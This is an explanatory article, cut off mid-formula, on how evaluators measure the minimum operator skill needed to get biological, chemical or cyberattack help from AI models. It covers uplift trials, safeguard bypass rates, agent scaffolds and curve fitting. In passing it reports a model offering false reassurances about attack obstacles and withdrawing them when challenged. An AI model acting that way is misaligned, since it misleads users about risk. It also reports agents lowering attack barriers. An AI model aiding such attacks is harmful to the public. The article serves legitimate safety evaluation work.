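# Measuring the minimum skill needed to get dangerous capabilities out of AI models

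## What the expertise floor is and why it matters

Some AI models can help with cyberattacks or with making biological and chemical weapons. How much danger this adds depends partly on who can use that help successfully. A model that can guide a patient amateur puts a weapon within reach of many more people than one that is useful only to a professional virologist. Evaluators therefore try to measure the minimum skill a person needs, as well as what the model can do.

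In September 2026 Anthropic described a comparison of experts and non-experts in the safety assessment of its model Claude Mythos 5.1. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence worked with the model on scenarios for catastrophic attacks, and rated the results largely feasible. The company's STEM Fellows, who have scientific training but took part as non-experts, tried to design a new or enhanced means of mass harm under similar instructions. Although the model did much of the design work for them too, their plans were rated only marginally feasible because the protocols and the operational side had large gaps.

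Differences in who notices mistakes probably explain part of the gap. Reviewers found order-of-magnitude errors in the model's output, figures that turned out to be guesses, and reassurances about practical obstacles that the model withdrew once a user challenged them. People who knew what to challenge tended to catch the errors, while others carried them forward. Refusals cannot explain much of the gap, because participants generally used a version of the model without safeguards, such as trained refusals and monitoring filters, that stop it from helping with harmful requests. The comparison is still rough, because the specialists graded their own scenarios and the fellows were not beginners. The fellows reported using their own subject knowledge to ask useful questions.

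The expertise floor is the lowest operator skill at which a stated harmful task succeeds with a stated probability, given the model, the software around it, the budget, the time and the safeguards. The operator is the person who uses the model to attempt the task. The floor depends on every item in that definition, so a model has no single floor. A 50% chance of success requires more skill than a 1% chance, and an operator with a month to try needs less skill than one with an afternoon. In principle, the floor is the point where a curve of success against skill crosses the chosen probability.

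Researchers mostly study the "expertise floor" under other names. Some ask whether AI lowers barriers to entry, or "expertise barriers". Others measure "novice uplift", which is how much better people with little or no training in a field perform its tasks with AI than similar people do with ordinary tools such as web search. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define human uplift studies as those that use randomised controlled trials or similar methods to measure how AI access affects human performance.

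Assessments of what a model adds can easily leave out the comparison with ordinary tools. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. Policymakers and the press took notice, but nobody had checked whether a search engine would have worked as well. Companies sometimes use the word "uplift" more strictly. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, "significant uplift" to a malicious actor means capabilities that the actor could not find anywhere else.

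Uplift measures how much novices improve with access to AI models, so even a large uplift can leave them well below the skill level that defines the floor. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on hard biology problems from about 5% to over 17%, which is a big gain, but they still failed on most of the problems.

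Testing people on the harmful task itself would be unethical, so evaluators use a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for example, novices attempted laboratory steps that model the workflow for producing a virus from its genetic material. An expertise floor measured this way applies directly only to the proxy task, and extending it to the real task requires further argument.

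### What a model can do and what an operator gets out of it

A person using a model may get results far below the best it can produce. Zhang and colleagues measured this gap by letting novices consult several leading 2025 models freely, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. On a molecular biology test, the assisted novices scored 0.25, while the models alone scored 0.49. The main exception to this pattern was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where assisted novices scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21. This result is somewhat suspect because a few participants found questions from the exam posted in full online.

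Elicitation is the work done after training to bring out what a model can do, such as prompting, adding tools or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). Small changes can matter. Goldstein and Sastry mention a finding that models did better when the request began with "Take a deep breath". Testers who conclude that a model cannot do something may only have failed to find the prompt or tool that would have shown otherwise. Goldstein and Sastry call this difficulty the capability elicitation problem, and add that the most advanced elicitation takes long experience with AI systems.

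In June 2026, Anthropic reached a similar view after testing Claude Mythos 5. Getting the best scientific performance out of a model still took substantial expertise in both science and language models, and often repeated attempts. The model's capabilities declined quickly when users steered it badly.

Some of this skill can be built into software. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep track of its work and act over many steps. An agent is a model in a scaffold that carries out a multi-step task with little human direction. Building the scaffold takes skill, but the person who later runs it may need much less. Anthropic expects scaffolds to become the main thing that distinguishes dangerous attackers, and cites an espionage campaign that it disrupted in November 2025. Those attackers used a fairly ordinary number of techniques, but they stood out because they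 used an agent to orchestrate the work.

Money can also substitute for some expertise. A token budget limits how much text a model may process on one task, counted in words and word fragments called tokens, and serves as a measure of the computing spent. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved agents' results on simulated networks by up to 59%. The operator needed no particular technical skill to get that gain.

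### Three skills an operator may need

An operator may need domain skill, AI-use skill and skill at getting past safeguards. Domain skill is knowledge and practice in the field of the task, such as virology or network security. Some parts of it are much harder to learn than others. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) arranges laboratory skills along a spectrum: a supervised beginner can pick up manual techniques such as pipetting in days, learning to run a protocol in order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. A model that supplies written instructions may help a good deal with running a protocol but very little with a beginner's manual technique.

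AI-use skill is the ability to prompt a model, equip it, check its output and recover from its errors. Using the models of mid-2025 took a fair amount of this skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed novices' AI conversations from the laboratory trial and found that those models performed much worse on low-quality prompts than the models of 2026 do.

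One person can supply the skill in using AI while another supplies the science, and Anthropic has run exercises that divide the work this way. For Claude Mythos 5, it paired each of six biologists with an expert in language models and asked each pair for a strategy to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus, a harmless problem of comparable difficulty. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist outperformed all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist. When Anthropic ran the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart. The samples were tiny, and every general biologist had a doctorate. Every biologist also worked with an AI expert, so the exercise cannot show how much that partner contributed.

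Skill at getting past safeguards matters only where safeguards are in place, and the evidence on how much of it a novice needs is mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the novices with AI gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than a measured success rate, because it is based on whether people mentioned trouble in their written responses. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*) found that half the participants with AI in a trial of cyberattack exercises met refusals. Of those participants, 40% needed three or more follow-up messages, so the safeguards at least slowed them down.

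A model can lower the demand for one of these skills and leave the others unchanged. Cybersecurity is the clearest example. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, nearly all participants failed the harder attack exercises, with or without 2025 chatbots. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues later gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's off-the-shelf agent (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity. The exercises now required almost no domain skill and only a little AI-use skill, to install the software and step in when a process hung. However, the researchers ran the agent themselves and did not test whether novices could get the same result.

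The pattern is different for software that predicts or designs proteins, which normally requires a specialist. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents built on seven models could run two such programs, using prompts with varying detail to imitate operators with different levels of biological knowledge. The agents managed many of the first steps, though few did so with perfect consistency, and extra biological detail in the prompt did not reliably improve the results. An operator's knowledge of biology therefore helped less than one might expect. However, the leading models whose developers keep the parameters private often refused, especially when a task involved viral proteins. For those models, safeguards could remain an obstacle even after operators need less biological knowledge.

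### Why a lower floor matters

Many more people have a little skill than have a lot, so each step down in the expertise floor adds more people than the last. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems, each year. Far fewer people can solve a laboratory failure that nobody has documented.

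A hypothetical example shows why the expertise floor matters so much. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if able to, regardless of training. If 10,000 people have the necessary skill, the expected number who are both able and willing is 0.01. If a new model lowers the floor to a level that 10 million people reach, the expected number is 10. This calculation assumes that willingness does not vary with training, which nobody has established, and that lack of skill is the only obstacle.

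The expertise floor describes how widely a capability has spread, but it can stay the same while a model makes a few trained people much more dangerous. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, it found that the model helped users in proportion to their scientific expertise, so an advance that brings beginners closer to a harmful task may help experts even more. This is one reason some developers' policies set separate thresholds for helping people with basic training and for replacing rare specialists.

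### What skill does not supply

An attack also takes materials, money, access and the wish to do harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, illustrates how these fit together with a ladder leading up to a gate. Its author, Carter Musheno, an intern at CSIS, uses the gate to mark the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The gate's height represents how difficult the outcome is to achieve, not how severe it would be. The rungs are whatever helps the actor reach the gate: expertise, but also money, infrastructure, personnel, authority or a way to distribute the product.

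Actors start with different shares of the skills and resources that a dangerous capability requires. A state or a well-equipped laboratory may already have most of them, and a lone amateur hardly any. AI can fill some of the gaps by supplying information, writing code or working through failures. It can write propaganda but can't provide an audience that trusts the source, and it can explain uranium enrichment but can't provide centrifuges. The same model may therefore bring one actor to the point of having the capability and leave another far short of it. An actor's remaining gaps can't be added up into a single measurement, because a missing laboratory and a missing year of training have no common unit.

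The expertise floor is a better measure of danger when the other things an attack requires are easy to get. It says little about nuclear weapons, because an ordinary person with perfect technical advice would still have no fissile material. Many cyberattacks are near the other extreme because they take place entirely on computers, which a model can operate directly.

Biology is harder to classify because sources differ on how much skill matters compared with physical obstacles. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats the skill to carry out complex protocols as one of the main barriers for novices, on the grounds that common equipment and reagents are enough, even for people of modest means. Musheno puts more weight on physical obstacles and wants governments to strengthen the screening of synthetic DNA orders. The two views are partly compatible,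 since laboratory equipment is easy to buy but a supplier can still refuse a particular order. If screening is weak, protection depends more on people lacking the necessary skills.

An attacker's intent is harder to assess than their skills or resources. Goldstein and Sastry treat the likelihood of misuse as depending on all three, as well as on the model, and they warn that security analysts often misjudge what adversaries will do with a technology. They recall that American analysts in the 1980s feared that publishing the source code for encryption would let the Soviet Union break into US networks. The threat came instead from criminals, who used encryption to hide what they were doing.

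## Sorting operators by skill and estimating the floor

To locate an expertise floor, evaluators must place people on a skill scale and measure how often people at each level succeed. Studies measure skill in very different ways, so a "novice" can be a biology undergraduate in one trial and a film graduate in another. These choices determine which skill levels a study can describe.

### How three studies define their groups

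*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports an eight-week laboratory trial run by the research group Active Site. Participants could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience in growing mammalian cells, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria), or qPCR (a method for measuring amounts of genetic material). They also had to be adults, read English well enough to follow technical protocols, and be available for the whole trial.

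Active Site then scored each person's experience from 0 to 30 by adding five scores of 0 to 6, for pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, qPCR, and putting DNA into cells to make a harmless virus. The group without AI averaged 4.4 and the group with AI 5.0, and 84% of all participants scored 10 or less. Pipetting accounted for just over half of the average total. Some of the experience may have come from the trial itself, because participants filled in the baseline surveys at the fifth session, after laboratory work had begun.

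Zhang and colleagues defined novices as people with little to no experience of complex biological experiments, and relied on self-reported backgrounds. They recruited ten participants from outside science and engineering, and 47 with a technical background who could program in Python. The first group fits its label only loosely, since two of the ten had studied computing, one had studied kinesiology alongside sociology, and one was taking a master's degree in psychology with a concentration in neuroscience.

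These two groups did different work, so they should not be treated as a lower and a higher point on one scale. The non-technical group answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Members of the technical group typically did a single coding task each, either with AI or without. A difference between the groups' scores could come from the people, the tasks or the design, and the study cannot separate these causes.

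The cyberattack trial by Aguirre and colleagues at the RAND Corporation comes closer to giving two points on a curve. They sorted 157 people into a novice tier and a technical tier, and compared how both did on the same chains of attack steps. The trial covered attackers below expert level in offensive cyber research, and the technical tier included people with some cybersecurity background, according to Sperisen and colleagues. The tiers rank participants by skill but don't measure the gap between them, so if the technical participants do better, we can't tell whether it took a little extra skill or a lot.

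### How well the definitions hold up

Self-reported skill is easy to collect but may be wrong. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) describes a project that looked for a better measure while screening 269 candidates for a two-day hacking experiment, of whom it kept 61. The project compared a practical hacking certificate with a custom capture-the-flag challenge, in which people break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. Certificate holders got further in the experiment than the others. Challenge scores correlated with progress at only 0.344, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The correlation would probably have been higher among all 269 candidates, since screening had already removed many of the weakest. Still, if a purpose-built test predicts performance this loosely, a questionnaire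 is unlikely to sort people precisely.

A different problem with student samples is that they can be more able than the general population. Active Site recruited around Boston, partly through local universities, and 81% of its participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological sciences and another third from other scientific and technical fields. The 127 people who took a test of nonverbal reasoning averaged about 115, one standard deviation above the population average of 100.

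That matters because reasoning was the one background measure that clearly predicted success at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyze this way. Each additional standard deviation in reasoning score multiplied the odds of success by 1.91. If the same relation held outside the sample, someone with an average score would have had roughly half the odds of a typical participant. The trial may therefore overstate what an ordinary person with equally little laboratory practice would achieve. No one knows whether the people who would attempt an attack are more like the students or the general population.

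A single score also doesn't show which skills a person has. Someone who has only pipetted, but a great deal, can get the same 6 out of 30 as someone with a little practice in cell culture, cloning and qPCR, though the second person is surely better prepared to produce a virus. The survey has no separate score for diagnosing failed experiments, the skill that takes longest to learn.

The score leaves out skill at using AI. Active Site tried to even out this skill by giving every participant four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to groups, but total use in the AI group still ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Neither self-reported experience with AI nor the amount of use predicted success at cell culture. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, some participants had already worked in prompt engineering or in evaluating language models, and some were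 expert red teamers, people who test systems by attacking them. The participants were novices in biology, but their results, including how rarely they mentioned trouble with safeguards, may not carry over to people who are new to both biology and AI.

When domain skill and AI-use skill both matter, the expertise floor is a set of minimum combinations of the two rather than a single point. The more biology someone knows, the less prompting skill they may need, and vice versa. A study that records only one skill averages over the other, so its estimate will change if the next sample differs in the unrecorded skill, for example by being better at using AI.

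Skill also changes during a long study. Active Site's 39 four-hour sessions add up to 156 hours, about twice the two weeks of full-time practice that the entry rule allowed. A participant who attended every session would no longer have qualified to join by the end. The trial therefore measures what people can do if they start as novices and have eight weeks to learn, which is sensible as long as the stated floor includes that time.

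### Task difficulty is not operator skill

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its cyber tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that these levels describe the skill and experience a human would need to complete the task. They rank tasks by how hard they are for people, rather than ranking operators by skill, and the model attempts the tasks as an agent.

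AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) defines a technical non-expert as someone like a data analyst, who has some technical expertise but knows little about security. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years of cybersecurity experience, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. Of the 70 tasks in the comparison, 18 were at the lowest level, 25 at apprentice, 19 at practitioner and 8 at expert. In the institute's December 2025 report, "apprentice" had instead meant less than one year of experience.

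In April 2026, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported AISI's finding that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert tasks. AISI's staff, who are skilled at this work, chose and ran the setup, so the result doesn't show that the model is dangerous only in the hands of experts or that any beginner could do the same. For one earlier model, the staff spent two weeks on concentrated experiments to improve the agent.

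The exercises that Sperisen and colleagues gave to Claude Code show how far apart the two scales can be. Even among technical participants who had chatbots and eight hours to work, nearly all had failed the harder exercises, but directing Claude Code through them took almost no domain skill.

A task's grade gives a rough upper limit on the floor. If someone with ten years of experience can do a task unaided, they can presumably still do it with a model, unless the model misleads them. The floor with AI could then be anywhere from ten years of experience to none. Finding it requires having people of different skill levels use the model, or at least running tests that imitate what they would do.

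Different token budgets also make it hard to compare success rates across skill levels. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview solved about 85% of apprentice tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 93% of practitioner tasks with a budget of 50 million, so the higher rate doesn't show that the harder tasks were easier for it.

"Time horizons", which express task difficulty as working time, need similar care. AISI estimated that by mid-2025 models had a 50% success rate on cyber tasks that take a human expert over an hour by hand. An operator using a model might spend two minutes or a whole day on the same task.

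### Estimating the floor from a curve

Suppose that a study has measured operators' skill on a sensible scale and recorded who succeeded at a task. A standard way to summarise the results is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, starts near zero for people with very little skill and rises towards certainty:

P(success | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(s − s50)))

Here s is the operator's skill, s50 is the skill at which success and failure are equally likely, and k is the steepness, or how quickly the chances of success improve with skill. Each extra point of skill multiplies the odds of success by exp(k), which is about 2.7 when k = 1.

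To find the floor at a chosen probability p, set the left side equal to p and solve for s. The odds, p/(1 − p), equal exp(k(s − s50)). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

floor at p = s50 − (1/k) ln((1 − p)/p)

At p = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so the floor is simply s50, and for smaller p it is lower.

In this invented example, skill runs from 0 to 10 and k = 1 for both models. An operator needs a skill of 6 for even odds of success with model A, but only 3 with model B.

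| Chosen probability of success | Floor with model A | Floor with model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 1.4 | −1.6 |

Two evaluators could correctly report different results for model A on the same task. One who requires a 50% chance of success could report that the model is useful only to people in the upper half of the skill scale, while one who requires 1% could report that it is useful to near-beginners. The negative value for model B means that, if the curve holds, even someone with no skill has a better than 1% chance of success.

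The models differ by three points in every row, but the practical effect depends heavily on the operator's skill. Of 1,000 operators with a skill of 1, about 7 would succeed with model A and 119 with model B, a seventeenfold increase. Of 1,000 with a skill of 8, about 881 would succeed with A and 993 with B.

The success probability used to define the floor should depend on the harm and on how many people might try. A 1% chance per operator is alarming for an attack that could kill thousands if many operators are willing, but a criminal planning petty fraud may not bother with a method that fails 99 times in 100. Retries also raise the odds, since ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each give about a 65% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are rarely independent, because someone who lacks a crucial piece of knowledge tends to fail the same way every time, so 65% probably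 overstates the attacker's chance. A floor means little unless the evaluators state the probability and whether it covers one attempt or many.

### What breaks the estimate

The curve has two unknowns, k and s50, and a study with one skill group cannot determine both. If 12% of a group at skill 1 succeed, a curve with k = 1 and s50 = 3 fits that result, but so does one with k = 0.5 and s50 = 5, and their 50% floors are two points apart. With two groups, the fitted curve will pass exactly through both points whatever the true shape is, so checking the shape takes at least three groups doing the same task, with known differences in skill between them. None of the three studies above meets that standard, although Active Site's individual scores could in principle stand in for groups.

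Some studies have far fewer participants. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), the group with AI consisted of one person, who used an agent-building framework to attempt five challenges from a competition that 29 people had entered the year before. Closely observing one learner can reveal a lot about where AI helps, but it cannot separate the effect of the AI from that person's talent. The person was also learning for almost a year, so their skill level changed during the study.

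The curve is hard to estimate precisely when few people succeed. In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI (about 5%) completed the core sequence of tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13%. On a scale where k = 1, this uncertainty alone can shift the estimated s50 by about two points, which is most of the difference between the invented models A and B.

A trial with a small sample can also miss a real change between conditions. In the logistic model, AI that doubles everyone's odds of success lowers the floor by ln(2)/k, or about 0.7 points when k = 1. The Active Site team calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core sequence. The floor could therefore have moved noticeably even if a trial finds no significant difference.

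When nobody succeeds, the data give only an upper limit on the plausible success rate, which a common rule of thumb puts at about 3 divided by the number of people who tried. To show that novices have less than a 1% chance, an evaluator would need around 300 of them to try and all of them to fail. That is about twice as many people as Active Site enrolled across both groups.

The formula also assumes that success rises with skill, and the scale may not measure the skill that matters. In the Active Site trial, prior biology experience barely affected success at cell culture. Each standard deviation of experience multiplied the odds by 1.02 (95% interval 0.72 to 1.43), which gives a k of about 0.02. Since 62% of all participants completed the task, the fitted curve would put the 50% floor about 25 standard deviations below the average participant, but the lowest possible survey score, zero,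 is only about one standard deviation below. The estimate is absurd because it comes from dividing by a k close to zero. The entry rule excluded anyone with more than a little experience, so the trial covered only a short, nearly flat stretch of the curve and does not show that experience is useless in a laboratory.

AI can change the steepness of the curve as well as its position. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day hacking competition in which Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Experienced teams gained a good deal, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed in other ways. Aguirre and colleagues found tentative signs of the opposite pattern, with larger gains for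 novices than for technical participants.

If AI does make the curve steeper, it can lower the floor at one success rate and raise it at another. In another invented case, people without AI have k = 0.5 and s50 = 6, and people with AI have k = 1.5 and s50 = 5. AI lowers the skill needed for a 50% chance of success from 6 to 5, but raises the skill needed for a 10% chance from about 1.6 to 3.5. An evaluator who looked only at the 50% floor would report that AI had lowered the skill needed, and would miss that the least skilled operators had become less likely to succeed.

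A capable agent can also flatten the curve, with high success rates at every skill level. If it completes a task from any reasonable request, the operator's domain skill no longer predicts success, and the scale has no floor to estimate. The remaining differences will then come from other factors, such as whether people can install the software or afford the tokens.

The riskiest step is extending the curve below the least skilled people in the study. Active Site's novices were mostly science students with above-average reasoning scores, and every participant whose background Zhang and colleagues list had at least some college education. A logistic curve never reaches zero, so it assigns everyone some chance of success. For the invented model A, an operator with no skill has about a 0.25% chance, which would mean about 2,500 successes if a million people tried. But if the task includes a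 step that no untrained person can get past, the true number is zero. Results from science students would fit both possibilities equally well, so only trials with less skilled participants could show which is correct.

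## How a trial with human participants measures uplift

To judge whether novices have reached the expertise floor, an evaluator needs to know how often they succeed with AI. To tell how much the AI contributed, the evaluator also needs to know how often similar people succeed without it. A randomised controlled trial measures both. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, which tends to even out differences in talent and motivation between the groups, and then compare the groups' results.

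### Choosing a scenario and a safe task

A trial starts with a threat scenario, which describes an imagined attacker, their goal and their resources. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) scenarios. Most scenarios gave a lone attacker $7,500 and the aim of causing at least 100 casualties. The researchers divided each attack into stages, such as materials acquisition and production, and asked participants to plan them. The researchers specified the weapon and target, so the study could not show whether a model helps people choose either one.

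Every scenario leaves out other ways to cause the same harm. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. One warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on unstudied pathways.

Since participants can't carry out the attack, researchers either stop at the planning stage or substitute harmless physical work. Gupta and colleagues had experts read the plans and estimate each one's chance of success. Nobody carried out the plans, so those estimates are informed opinion. Active Site's trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used real laboratory work and judged success by measurements, such as the share of cells still alive. However, participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or carry the product of one task into the next, so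 the trial left out several obstacles a real project would face.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check proxy tasks. Researchers would rate tasks on features such as complexity, required expertise and time, calculate how similar any two tasks are, and test whether results on one predict results on others like it. They would rely on a proxy only if it explained more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. This is a modest standard, since almost three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. The paper's worked example also uses invented numbers. Even a proxy that met the standard would have been tested only against other safe tasks. Nobody can run the trial on the dangerous task, so researchers would still have to judge how similar the proxy is to it.

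Specialists can offer that judgement, but they may be wrong. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) about the Active Site trial. Most thought that success at the trial's tasks would correlate closely with the ability to construct an influenza virus. Most had also overestimated how many participants would succeed, which is a reason to be cautious about their views on the harder task.

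### Recruiting and training participants

Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so students and professionals stand in for them. Gupta and colleagues set both a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for most scenarios. For the biological scenario, participants needed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology, but could not have completed a degree in the life sciences. The results therefore provide little evidence about people with no scientific education.

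Stand-ins also have different motives from real attackers. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people doing written tasks an hourly rate, with no reward for good answers. This gave participants little reason to cheat, but also less reason to persist than a determined attacker would have.

Participants' skill with AI affects the result too. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning about it. Researchers can train participants first, as Active Site did. Both groups need the training, because giving it only to the AI group would mix the effect of the training with that of the models. Such a trial measures uplift for novices with some instruction in AI, which may be the more useful figure if most people will soon have that much experience anyway.

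### Assigning people to groups

Active Site had an independent statistician assign participants using a public source of random numbers, so staff could not steer promising people into one group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends measuring expertise and AI skill beforehand and randomising among people with similar levels. For logistical reasons, Active Site separated participants only by morning or afternoon session before randomising, but the resulting groups were well matched.

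Some designs use the same people twice. In the Amazon study, one group planned with the model and another planned without it. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second, to show whether AI helps people improve a plan they already have. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of any improvement could have come from the second day of work.

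The control group usually has the internet but no AI, which is hard to enforce now that search engines include AI answers. Active Site supplied laptops and blocked AI tools on the devices and the network. It also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post questions. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. When people in the control group use AI, the trial usually underestimates how much AI helps, which is more dangerous in a safety test than overestimating it.

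An internet-only control is also becoming less realistic, as fewer people work without AI. To measure what a new model adds to the tools people already use, evaluators should give the control group older models. But a series of these trials could each show a small gain while novices' ability rose a lot in total, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the success rate with AI as well as the uplift, since the skill floor depends on that rate.

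### Scoring and analysing the results

Graders may score a result more generously if they know which group it came from. Active Site therefore gave participants code names and tested samples from both groups together. After the trial ended, the team lowered the amount of virus required for success, because the limited supplies it had given participants made the original target unrealistic. It made this change before learning who had been in which group, so it could not have chosen the new target to favour either one.

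Gupta and colleagues also didn't tell their graders which group each plan came from. At least two technical experts and two specialists in the operational side of attacks scored each plan, and another expert joined when their scores differed widely.

Participants always know whether they are using a chatbot because, as Zhang and colleagues note, AI has no placebo. Having AI may make people more confident or more willing to persist, and being denied it may discourage them. These effects make it harder to isolate what the model contributes. They matter less for estimating what attackers could do, because attackers would also know that they had AI.

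Before seeing the results, researchers should fix the main outcome and the test they will use. Otherwise, they can try many comparisons and report whichever one looks best. They should also analyze all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, including those who drop out. Active Site's main analysis included the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. Leaving them out could have skewed the comparison if, for instance, struggling participants were more likely to quit when they had no AI.

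### Human alone, AI alone, and human with AI

Vaccaro and colleagues ask for at least three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. If H, AI and HAI stand for performance in these conditions, the uplift ratio is

U = HAI / H

and the synergy ratio is

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

where max(H, AI) is the larger of the two. A U above 1 means that people did better with AI than without it. An S above 1 means that the combination beat both the person and the model working separately.

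The AI-alone condition helps explain the uplift. Suppose unaided novices score 10%, the model alone scores 60% and novices with the model score 30%. Then U is 3 and S is 0.5, because the novices tripled their score but reached only half of the model's. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in which novices were about four times as accurate with AI as without it, but often did worse than the models alone. In such cases, better user training or software might lower the floor without changing the model.

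The AI-alone score depends on elicitation. For most of their tests, Zhang and colleagues gave the models only the questions, with no worked examples. On a long virology task, they counted refusals as zero. A more skilled setup could have raised the AI-alone score and reduced S. Researchers generally can't include an AI-alone condition in a laboratory trial, because a chatbot can't do the physical work.

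### Where the uplift ratio misleads

A ratio is easy to understand, but it can rank dangers in the wrong order. If AI raises novices' success rate from 1% to 5%, U is 5, and if it raises the rate from 20% to 60%, U is 3. But the second change adds 40 successes per hundred people, while the first adds 4. If the floor is the lowest skill level that gives at least a 50% chance of success, only the second change lowers it to the novices' level.

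The ratio also has a ceiling. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so if 25% of people succeed without AI, U can't exceed 4. If a policy set its alarm threshold at U = 5, no model could reach it on that task, even if the model let every novice succeed.

Vaccaro and colleagues value the ratio partly because it has no units, which lets researchers compare studies that score performance differently. The comparison works only when zero on the scale means no performance at all. For example, if a score rises from 2 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, U is 2. If graders had numbered the same scale from 1 to 11, the score would rise from 3 to 5, and U would be about 1.7.

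When nobody succeeds without AI, H is zero and the ratio U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has made a previously incapable person capable, and say that it calls for the highest level of scrutiny. This makes sense if H really is zero, but a trial can show only that nobody in the control group succeeded. Suppose that 0 of 50 people succeed without AI and 1 of 50 succeeds with it. U is infinite because of one person, who might have succeeded anyway, since the true success rate without AI could be as high as about 6%. At least five people with AI would have to succeed for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a standard one-sided test. U would also be infinite if all 50 succeeded, which would be far more alarming. Reporting the two success rates and the difference between them avoids most of these problems.

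### Why "no significant difference" does not mean safe

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if one at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time when AI had no effect. A small trial can easily miss this standard even when AI helps. Vaccaro and colleagues list earlier studies with as few as eight people per condition. They also list an Anthropic trial in which people using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as people without it. The difference was not significant, but the result is hardly reassuring because the model may have raised scores by 70%.

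Evaluators who want to claim that a model adds little can use an equivalence test. They decide how large an uplift would matter, then test whether the data rule out an effect that large. In the common version, two one-sided tests, they check that the effect is below an upper limit and above a lower one. Both tests pass if the whole 90% confidence interval falls between the limits.

The Active Site trial found no significant difference on its core sequence of tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift ratio was 0.24 to 2.62, and the corresponding 90% interval is roughly 0.3 to 2.2. The result therefore rules out a fivefold uplift, but not a doubling. Anyone who wanted to use it as evidence of safety would have to justify a limit that allows a doubling, preferably before seeing the data.

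### How many people a trial needs

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the Active Site trial, and AI doubles this to 13.2%. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

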